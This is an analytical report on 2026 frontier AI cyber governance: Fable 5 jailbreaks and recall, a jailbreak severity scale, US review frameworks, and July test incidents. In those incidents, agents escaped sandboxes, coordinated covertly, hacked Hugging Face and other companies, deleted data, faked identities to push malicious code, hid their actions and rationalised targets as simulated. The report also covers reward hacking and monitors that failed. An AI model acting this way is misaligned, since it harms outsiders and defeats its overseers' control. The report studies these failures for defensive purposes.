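A smaller private contest did use Fable 5, and none of its 2,000 submissions succeeded. If the submissions were independent and about equally good, that result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about one in 670. Anthropic also acknowledged that contestants could not connect their own software directly to the model, which ruled out highly automated attacks. A criminal with a paid account would not face this restriction.

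Other tests showed a clear improvement on earlier models. An automated attacker that Anthropic built from Opus 4.7 completed 73% of a set of mostly simple offensive tasks against Opus 4.7 with its usual safeguards, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable 5. But one outside firm, Trajectory Labs, got Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's safeguards to exploit a vulnerability in the Firefox browser. The firm needed five days to make its method work against the launch version, and it found no universal method.

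AISI's result deserves more weight than the contests because its experts attacked the final safeguards on Fable 5 itself. Within a few hours they got answers to individual questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably get it through a long task. AISI warned that these times did not measure the strength of the safeguards, since its team had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test. But the experts were still making progress when Anthropic launched the model, and they thought changes to their attack might get the model to carry out complete tasks.

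### From Amazon's report to the redeployment

Researchers at Amazon bypassed the filter and got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The researchers' report reached the government within days of the launch.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It applied inside the United States as well as abroad and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The government had never before used such powers to restrict an AI model, according to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). (CNAS, the Center for a New American Security, is a Washington think tank.)

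Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon and trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers found both versions extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the directive.

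The government restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, after almost three weeks offline. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. The new classifier that came with the agreement flags harmless coding and debugging more often than the old one did.

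### Whether the recall was justified

The directive gave no details of the government's concern, so the case for it rests on second-hand accounts, but it is stronger than Anthropic's statements suggest. In April, Anthropic had warned that the spread of Mythos-level abilities could have severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security. In June it released the same class of model to the public, with only safeguards to block those abilities, and a source that the administration called a "highly credible trusted partner" got past the safeguards within days. CNAS adds that Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and take the model offline. CyberScoop reports that Amazon's findings convinced officials that jailbreaks giving access to the most dangerous abilities would soon follow.

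On this reasoning, it hardly matters that the vulnerabilities in the report were minor, because any bypass is evidence about the filter. The same reasoning also implies that the government should act before a bypass yields something catastrophic, since Anthropic can restore a suspended model in a day but nobody can take back an exploit. On the night of the directive, Albergotti (2026) wrote in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that if Mythos is really that dangerous, Fable 5 may be too. He thought the government might be overreacting, but that Anthropic, after years of urging officials to take AI dangers seriously, would have to accept some of the responsibility.

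Anthropic replied that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. When it gave other models the same task, several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. If Anthropic is right, the recall took a product from customers and the best tool from defenders without denying attackers anything.

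Anthropic also objected to the precedent, arguing that every developer's safeguards have narrow jailbreaks, so recalling models whenever one is found would stop nearly all new releases. In April, AISI had found within six hours a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a more serious kind of failure, and the government had not used export controls against that model. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted them to do so through a legal process with clear rules and technical evidence.

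Anthropic's comparison is convincing about what Fable 5 produced, and anyone with the report and access to the same models could repeat it. It is less convincing about the technique. Anthropic said that the technique "did not expose" abilities unique to Mythos-class models, which is a weaker claim than saying that testers had tried it on problems only such a model can solve and had failed. Anthropic also described the incident as routine defensive work, which fits the search for vulnerabilities better than the exploit. In July, Anthropic listed exploit development among the things Fable 5 should block, and its first public statement had not mentioned the exploit.

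The directive was a poor remedy even if the worry was sound. A jailbreak is dangerous whoever uses it, yet the order would have let American criminals keep using Fable 5 while barring foreign engineers at Anthropic who might have helped to repair it. The order also covered Mythos 5, whose cyber safeguards Anthropic had deliberately lifted, so the hole in Fable 5's filter was not new evidence about that model. Suspending only Fable 5, briefly and for all users, while testers tried the technique on harder problems would have been much easier to defend. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the controls but called the episode an example of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

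Later releases support Anthropic's view that the vulnerability-finding was low risk. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5, released in July, lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, a technique more typical of attackers, who tend not to have the source code. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, reports that Fable 5.1 allows source-code searches too. Within three months of the recall, Anthropic was offering by default most of what the Amazon researchers had needed a bypass to obtain. A classifier can detect whether a user has supplied source code, so this boundary is easier to apply than one based on what rival models can do.

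Fable 5.1 raises fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, but more than Opus 5 does. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's safeguards and got no complete exploit from the model alone.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

In June, the government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious a jailbreak was and had no agreed way to measure it. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* traces the idea to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first. The new scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

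*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes how a reviewer scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores. If the score on the first axis, capability gain, is zero, the reviewer stops and records CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which the reviewer can raise but not lower. Reasons to raise it include an output that is dangerous by itself, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software, and a weakness that the developer cannot fix soon.

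The table applies the scale to the Amazon case. The scores are illustrative, and neither Anthropic nor the government assigned them. They assume every axis runs from 0 to 4, as the capability gain axis does.

| Axis | What it measures | If Anthropic's comparison settles the matter | If the technique might also work on harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond tools they already have | 0: weaker models do the same work | 2: some help to people who are already skilled |
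| Breadth | How many different offensive tasks it works on | No score needed | 1: several vulnerabilities, one exploit |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | No score needed | 2: the model does part of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | No score needed | 1: professional researchers found it and reported it privately |
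| Result | | CJS-0 | 6 out of 16, so above CJS-0 |

The disagreement is entirely about the score for capability gain. On the facts Anthropic reported, that score is zero and the other three axes don't matter. An official who suspected that the technique would work on harder problems could reasonably give it a two. The scale cannot settle which score is right, but it shows what to test. Somebody other than Anthropic, such as CAISI, could run the technique on vulnerabilities that only a Mythos-class model can find.

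Because the scale measures gain against existing tools, ratings go out of date. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in a common piece of software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it then would have rated highly, but would score zero today because every scanner already detects the flaw. Comparing against existing tools is sensible for judging immediate harm, but a jailbreak's rating can fall because competitors have caught up, even if the filter has not improved.

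The scale also rates each finding separately. Ten trivial bypasses of a filter in a week would each rate CJS-0, even though ten failures suggest that a serious one may follow. Officials had roughly this worry in June, but the scale can't reflect it unless the findings can be combined into something worse.

CNAS proposed a rival set of axes four days before Anthropic published its outline. Three of them (universality, unlocks and diffusion) largely overlap with Anthropic's. The fourth, depth, separates a jailbreak that yields one answer from one that lasts through a conversation or a long task that the model carries out by itself. Depth is a useful addition for cyber-capable agents because Anthropic's scale would capture it only indirectly. AISI's jailbreaks increased in depth before the launch, progressing from single answers to several steps of an attack. CNAS also wants the government to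 have a standing process for reproducing each reported jailbreak, testing it on other companies' models and matching the response to the severity.

Anthropic called its July text an early draft but was still using the same four axes on 1 September, when it reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Opus 5. For the most severe cases, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using to cripple a power grid, it promises to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

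### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which set out a much less strict review. It gave several agencies 60 days to create a test and a procedure.

The test is a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order does not define that term. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The NSA gathers foreign signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks.

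The procedure is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, and the two can choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early, to strengthen critical infrastructure. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so government review would fall between the developer's own tests and restricted live access. An earlier version of the order allowed 90 days, and Trump declined to sign it because he feared it would stifle innovation, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

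The order bars using this section to create a mandatory licence or any other requirement for government permission before a release. That limit applies only to the section itself. Export controls rest on other powers, and the Commerce Department used them on Fable 5 ten days after the order. After that, developers deciding whether to volunteer a model knew that the government could block it anyway.

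Other pressures make the scheme less voluntary than it looks. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, advised developers that staying out could hurt their chances of winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners themselves. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part, if the criteria covered too few models, or if 30 days was too short to find the risks.

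NIST, CAISI's parent body, already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major models for testing before and after launch. Officials had helped attack Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release, but the government still took action against the model three days after launch. The testing could not settle whether the release should stand, because the government and the model's developer had not agreed which later findings would justify a recall.

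The order only partly filled that gap, because it provides for a threshold for capability but not for the strength of safeguards, which the dispute over Fable 5 was entirely about. Anthropic's promises after the recall address safeguards more directly. For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, the company promised to give government testers early access to both the model and its safeguards, and to assign technical staff to help them. It also promised to notify officials quickly when someone finds a significant jailbreak.

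### The unpublished framework of August

On Monday 3 August the White House said it had finished the voluntary framework on time. It would not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. The order had classified the test and its threshold, but not the framework. A White House official said the government did not have to share the framework with everyone just because it was unclassified. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

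The next day, officials presented the framework to leading AI companies at the White House, and the companies agreed to it. Most of what outsiders know about its contents comes from people familiar with the meeting. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that it covers closed models (those whose parameters the developer does not release) if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a risk to national security. One of her sources said that nobody had clearly defined either condition.

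Companies are to submit models as close to launch as possible, not early checkpoints. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs all access, and limits apply to the company's own staff as well. If the reports are right, the limits on staff cover internal use, which most company thresholds leave out. Submission just before launch weakens these limits, because the developer may already have been running the model on its own computers for months.

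Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework, and Nolan's sources disagreed about whom that helps. Developers of such models face fewer hurdles and may catch up with the leaders more easily. But customers may prefer closed models that seem to have government approval, and some companies don't know whether they could submit an open-weight model.

Excluding open-weight models is hard to justify on security grounds, because review before release matters most for models that nobody can withdraw afterwards. The US government is also particularly worried about Chinese open-weight models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A voluntary American scheme would have little influence over those companies, which may be part of the reason for the exclusion, but this does not explain why American developers of open-weight models should escape review.

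### Whether a secret threshold can work

There are good reasons to keep the test's tasks secret. A developer that knew them could train its model on them, deliberately or by accident. The NSA may also want to use vulnerabilities or techniques that it cannot reveal.

The government could keep every task classified and still announce a numerical threshold like the one in METR's example framework. A developer might then hold a model's score just below the threshold to avoid review, but because review is voluntary, such a developer can already avoid it by not volunteering.

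A secret threshold gives developers little guidance while they are making their main decisions about training and safeguards. They can ask whether a particular model qualifies, but if the government wants only models that are nearly ready for launch, the answer comes after those decisions. Anthropic doubled the number of people working on its cyber safeguards in the month before it launched Fable 5. A company that learned of its model's status 30 days before launch would have to do the same in a hurry or postpone the release. Large developers can reduce the problem by hiring staff with security clearances and talking to officials early. Small developers may not be able to, and Nolan's source said only a handful of companies attended the briefing.

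Outsiders can check even less, because if the NSA never announces a covered model, they can't tell whether no model met the threshold, developers withheld their models, or officials raised the threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that secrecy would let the government widen or narrow its review without telling anyone. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that wants stricter rules, objected that rules meant to stop companies from endangering the public don't work if only the companies know them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes such rules, disliked the secrecy for a different reason and called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

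The government could fix some of this without declassifying any task. It could publish the name of each covered model once it is on sale, the number of models that developers submitted, and the date of every change to the threshold. Outsiders could then compare the list with public test results. If AISI reported that a model could take over a well-protected network and the model was missing from the list, journalists and members of Congress could ask why. Congressional staff with clearances could inspect the threshold itself. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants to go further and have a civilian agency oversee frontier AI, because she believes the public cannot see or question decisions made inside the national security agencies.

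## July 2026, when agents under test acted on real systems

The White House's August framework asks developers for models that are nearly ready to launch, and by then the riskiest tests are usually over. Between 21 July and 4 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that, during cyber tests, agents had attacked real people or companies that the testers had not meant to target. CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026) called OpenAI's case the first publicly known incident in which models escaped an isolated test and hacked another company. Anthropic later found an earlier break-in of this kind, from January, in its own records.

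| | OpenAI: ExploitGym | AISI: two cyber ranges | Anthropic: challenges built by a partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended isolation | Sandbox with no direct internet access | Sandbox separate from AISI's other systems, with the internet open on purpose | Simulation with no internet access |
| What the agents could reach | The internet, through a shared internal service | The internet | The internet, because of a misconfiguration |
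| Safeguards off | Classifiers, the usual instructions to the model, automatic review of risky actions | The developers' cyber classifiers | Cyber safeguards |
| What the agents reached | Parts of Hugging Face, two outside accounts, OpenAI's own research systems | A public software project, its maintainer and other people | Several companies and a public software repository |
| Time to detection | Nine days from the start of the break-in | Up to three days, then under an hour to contain | Found by searching old records, about seven months later in the oldest case |
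| Known harm | Agents took credentials, private data and four private code repositories | None found | Agents copied and deleted one company's data, and 15 systems installed a malicious package |

### Two months of warnings at OpenAI

ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find a vulnerability and write a working exploit for it. Agents need to install software to do this, so OpenAI gave them an internal service that supplied packages without connecting the sandbox itself to the internet. Many agents shared one login to that service.

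On 8 May, an agent in training got a task that required files it could not open. It tried to reach the internet through the package service and failed. Within a week, other agents were using the service to leave each other notes asking for missing files, and by 26 May some had got online. An internal team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access around that time.

ExploitGym agents took administrator control of the service on 26 June. A security tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced it to the test and saw that agents were using the service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop. The agents kept going until the service collapsed under their activity on 4 July. OpenAI then found the takeover, rebuilt the service, removed the shared login and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after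 midnight.

The decision of 27 June looks bad in hindsight, and OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have led it to act sooner. But the decision is understandable, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to produce traffic that looks like hacking, and staff may have taken an alert as a sign that the test was working. OpenAI adds that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or grasp what it meant. The July repair was also weaker than it should have been. It closed the holes the agents had used but still relied on a complicated piece of shared software to contain them, and they found another, previously unknown hole.

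### Hugging Face noticed first

The agents inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, might hold the answers to their tasks. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of the workers that serve its datasets, gained administrator-level access to one of its computing clusters, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from the first worker to control across several clusters in less than 13 hours. They also proposed a change to Hugging Face's own code, which never went into use.

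Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

Two days later, agents running a different internal model took control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and read 956 stored passwords and keys. An alert went off at 12:03 UTC. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, three minutes after the agents had solved their assigned task. While cleaning up, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials, and on 20 July the two companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same intrusion.

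OpenAI discovered the connection through an alert from a separate attack on OpenAI itself, not through its monitoring of the original agents. Hugging Face's investigators already had a trace of OpenAI's systems in their records, so the connection would probably have come out anyway.

### Tasks that no model had solved

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model has ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one ((0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700)).

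ExploitGym's developers had warned that some of its tasks might be impossible. OpenAI considers the unsolved tasks a significant factor, and the figures fit that explanation, but very hard tasks could have had the same effect as impossible ones. An agent that solves its task quickly has no reason to ask for help, while one that fails keeps working, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer it let them reason.

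OpenAI reviewed old training runs and found that its grading had sometimes rewarded agents for copying hidden answers or probing the systems around them. Both habits became more common as training went on. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could use with its safeguards on, played a smaller part.

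In early experiments, giving agents the instructions and software that OpenAI's customers get reduced their tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. The isolated test ran without that setup.

### The attempted attack on an open-source project

AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. In ten of those runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations. This happened in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. The other five models took no such action, though they had only 44 runs between them.

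In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only inside an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that several cases came close to causing harm and that people's vigilance had prevented it.

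On 28 July, three days after the agents became active, a general security monitor detected unusual data leaving a test machine. The response was quick and good, but AISI had nothing in place to monitor the tests themselves as they ran.

Difficult tasks also contributed here. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that it could succeed only by going beyond the task. But other agents behaved the same way with correct instructions, so the bad prompt can't be the whole explanation. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, since it hadn't been clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction.

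### Claude in a simulation that was connected to the internet

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner. In each, the prompt described a fictional scenario and told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. The prompts also did not specify which systems Claude could attack. Individual runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work.

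- Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and from one of them the model got into a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Four separate runs attacked this company.
- An internal research model broke into accounts belonging to third parties, then stopped when it worked out that they were real.
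- In January, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after finding that it could not abort its task.

Anthropic disclosed the first three break-ins on 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth in August, in a batch the first search had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. That scan also picked up all four known cases, which is some reassurance. But no alarm during the tests had alerted Anthropic to the break-ins.

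These incidents received less attention than the attack on Hugging Face, but the deleted records are the clearest damage to an outsider in any of the three disclosures.

### What Mythos 5 made of the evidence

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures. Claude had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the systems around it were simulated, and the company accepted this as what Claude believed. By September, Anthropic had withdrawn that interpretation and regretted basing such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on Claude's own account of them.

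Anthropic changed its mind because of a set of experiments. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the PyPI incident, with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model became more willing to acknowledge possible harm but attacked about as often, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence separately, those copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than the model had been while pursuing its goal. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5's reasoning had been biased and reckless.

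AISI reached a similar conclusion about its own incident. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AISI, 2026) introduced a replay that *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. During a long run, software condenses the earlier part of an agent's record into a summary. The researchers stopped the record just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code, edited the summary, and let the model continue with simulated tools. They inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They also asked the model directly whether an attack would be harmful and out of scope.

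After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that it would be. With all 16 edits in place, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

The model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found, in every model, supported the conclusion that the target was simulated and the attack could therefore go ahead. Mythos 5 produced more of these arguments than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability is unlikely to explain them.

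One objection is that the replay was a simulation, and a model might have answered the direct question as if the story were true while acting on a correct suspicion that nothing was at stake. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it so often suspected a simulation. In their larger set of scenarios, however, Mythos 5 stated in fewer than 10% of runs that its tools' results were fabricated. During the original incident, the maintainer was real and the model still attacked.

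Anthropic's September assessment had also reported that no Claude coordinated with other agents or tried to conceal its actions in the company's own four incidents. But both happened on AISI's range. Mythos 5 covered up its activity, and one agent left accounts and instructions that agents in later runs found and used. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined these runs in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

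### How much better the newer models are

AISI also wrote 100 simulated scenarios in which an agent has a cyber task, a permitted target and a history of failed attempts. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the task, and the main reason models gave when they did not try.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
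|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's result of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, since GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the attack to fail. Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had reported that Astra did this more often than the two earlier OpenAI models.

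The trend among Anthropic's models since Mythos 5 looks excellent, but the investigators are unsure what caused it. In September, Anthropic hypothesised that better training was responsible, and showed that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that the newer models are also much better at noticing when they are being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently elsewhere, and AISI can't separate the two explanations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents this as a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI.

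Anthropic's own replication found much higher rates for the newer models than AISI did. In a scenario based on Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, compared with 1% or less in AISI's results. The scenarios and definitions of harm differed, so neither figure is wrong, but the gap is too wide to use either one to estimate how these models would behave in another setting.

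### Engineering faults and faults of behaviour

Four of the causes were engineering faults that people could have fixed without changing the model. OpenAI placed a shared service inside its isolation and relied on it to stay secure. AISI granted internet access by default. Anthropic's tests gave Claude a false description of its surroundings. Nobody was watching the runs with a monitor designed to catch an agent leaving its task. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked as planned, and the same is very likely true of the incidents at OpenAI and AISI.

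But the engineering faults only partly explain the attacks, which also depended on the model's behaviour. A model with an open connection can leave it alone or, as AISI had expected, use it to download a tool. This model invented people to deceive a volunteer maintainer, and carried on after it had good evidence that the target was real.

The problems with unsolvable tasks and long runs came partly from the test and partly from the agents. Some tasks had no permitted solution, which was a fault in the test, but the agents were also at fault because they attacked outsiders when they could have reported failure. Testers can reasonably use long runs to find the limit of a model's ability, but these also give a stuck agent many more hours in which to try something forbidden.

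Opus 4.7 is the hardest case to classify. It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because the name matched and the machine was reachable. A human penetration tester who did that would be in serious trouble, even with a misleading brief. Yet when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 obeyed "DO NOT ATTACK" in 22 of 25 samples. Together, these results suggest that a clear and true statement of scope is well worth including, though 3 failures in 25 are far too many to rely on it alone.

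OpenAI saw cheating and probing increase during the training of the models involved, while Anthropic found examples of biased reasoning in its training records but no increase over time and no single root cause. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favours finishing the task over staying within limits. They call their evidence indirect because they don't have the developers' training data.

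OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring system, which reads models' reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. When Anthropic tried a similar monitor on the Mythos 5 incident, it missed the problem because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. Monitors that rely on a model's reasoning work well when that reasoning is open about cheating, as it was with OpenAI's agents, but badly when it justifies the behaviour, as in the Mythos 5 incident. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, caught these behaviours reliably. The companies ran all these tests on incidents they had already studied, so the monitors could perform worse on a new kind of failure.

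### AISI's new testing rules

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident and promised to make three changes before resuming them. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that AISI had made all three changes, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, and could restart most of its evaluations.

The first change is that AISI now closely restricts network access for cyber ranges, as it already did in its other evaluations. The second is live monitoring that can flag or block actions outside a test's scope. The third is that testers, when designing a test, are to assume that a capable model may try to exceed its task, to limit in advance what it could do if it tried, and to check that the task can be solved by the intended route.

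In July, AISI relied on the models' training to keep them away from outsiders. In October, its position was that the environment must prevent harm even if the model misbehaves.

The incidents reduced outside testing in other ways too. Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations and, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI's pre-release tests. Whatever Anthropic's reasons were, the government body with the most experience of testing such models had no chance before the release to examine the successor to the model that had caused most of the trouble.

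### Entry requirements for the first stage

Company frameworks set few conditions for isolated tests, and the July incidents are a strong argument for adding some. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never going to be released, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered it. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) makes the general point that risks now emerge during development.

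Several requirements follow from what went wrong. Before an agent runs without safeguards, someone outside the test team should try to break the isolation, including through every service the agents share. A person or a program should show that each task has a permitted solution, and the agent should have a way to give up, which the early version of Opus 4.6 apparently lacked. The prompt should describe the setting truthfully and name the permitted targets. A monitor should be running, and whoever answers its alerts should be expected to stop the test before investigating. Better detection would not have been enough at OpenAI on 27 June, because the detection worked but the decision about how to respond was wrong.

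The last of these will meet the most resistance, because cyber tests set off alerts constantly and stopping for every one would make them slow and expensive. But stopping a test wastes some computing and delays the work by a few days, while the decision to carry on in June led to a break-in at another company within three weeks.

Governments and companies have begun to write such rules down. In *Securing AI testing environments*, published on 12 November, the Australian government tells organisations to use credentials they can revoke quickly and to rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Outside partners must now meet Anthropic's requirements before they run an unreleased model without cyber safeguards, and OpenAI has tightened isolation and monitoring across its research. The Australian guidance is advice, though, and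 the companies can rewrite their own rules. AISI has said it does not want to impose requirements on developers.

Even careful testers make mistakes, so no test should rely on a single requirement. The setup error in AISI's Zero Energy range affected only the measurement because the internet was off.

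## GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026: the first release of a model rated Critical

OpenAI was still rebuilding its research systems after the Hugging Face break-in when it got early test results for its next model, GPT-6 Astra. On 6 August the company concluded it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, the higher of the two cyber levels in its framework. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this the next day and said that Astra had played no part in the break-in. OpenAI began releasing the model 27 days later.

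| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security controls |
| 18 August | Still had its largest planned training run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted that run |
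| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Began the release with business customers in its Daybreak programme |
| The following days | Extended it to paying ChatGPT users and to developers |
| 17 November | Released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra |

OpenAI began a phased release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, though many accounts give that as the date of general release. Business customers with Daybreak access got it first, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared this to Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos. But Anthropic kept Mythos Preview restricted for two months before releasing a model of that class to the public, while OpenAI planned to widen access to Astra within days. The first Daybreak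 organisations also got Astra with its full cyber safeguards on. Only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work, so OpenAI had little experience of its offensive skills on live systems when the public got access.

### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI ordered the two-week pause because of the Hugging Face break-in. It affected reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, and covered some of Astra's training. The longer hold applied to larger runs for future versions of Astra, so the run that restarted on 28 August was for those versions, not for the model that went on sale six days later.

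Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the delay perhaps the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. In April, Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview, but this limited the model's release, not its development.

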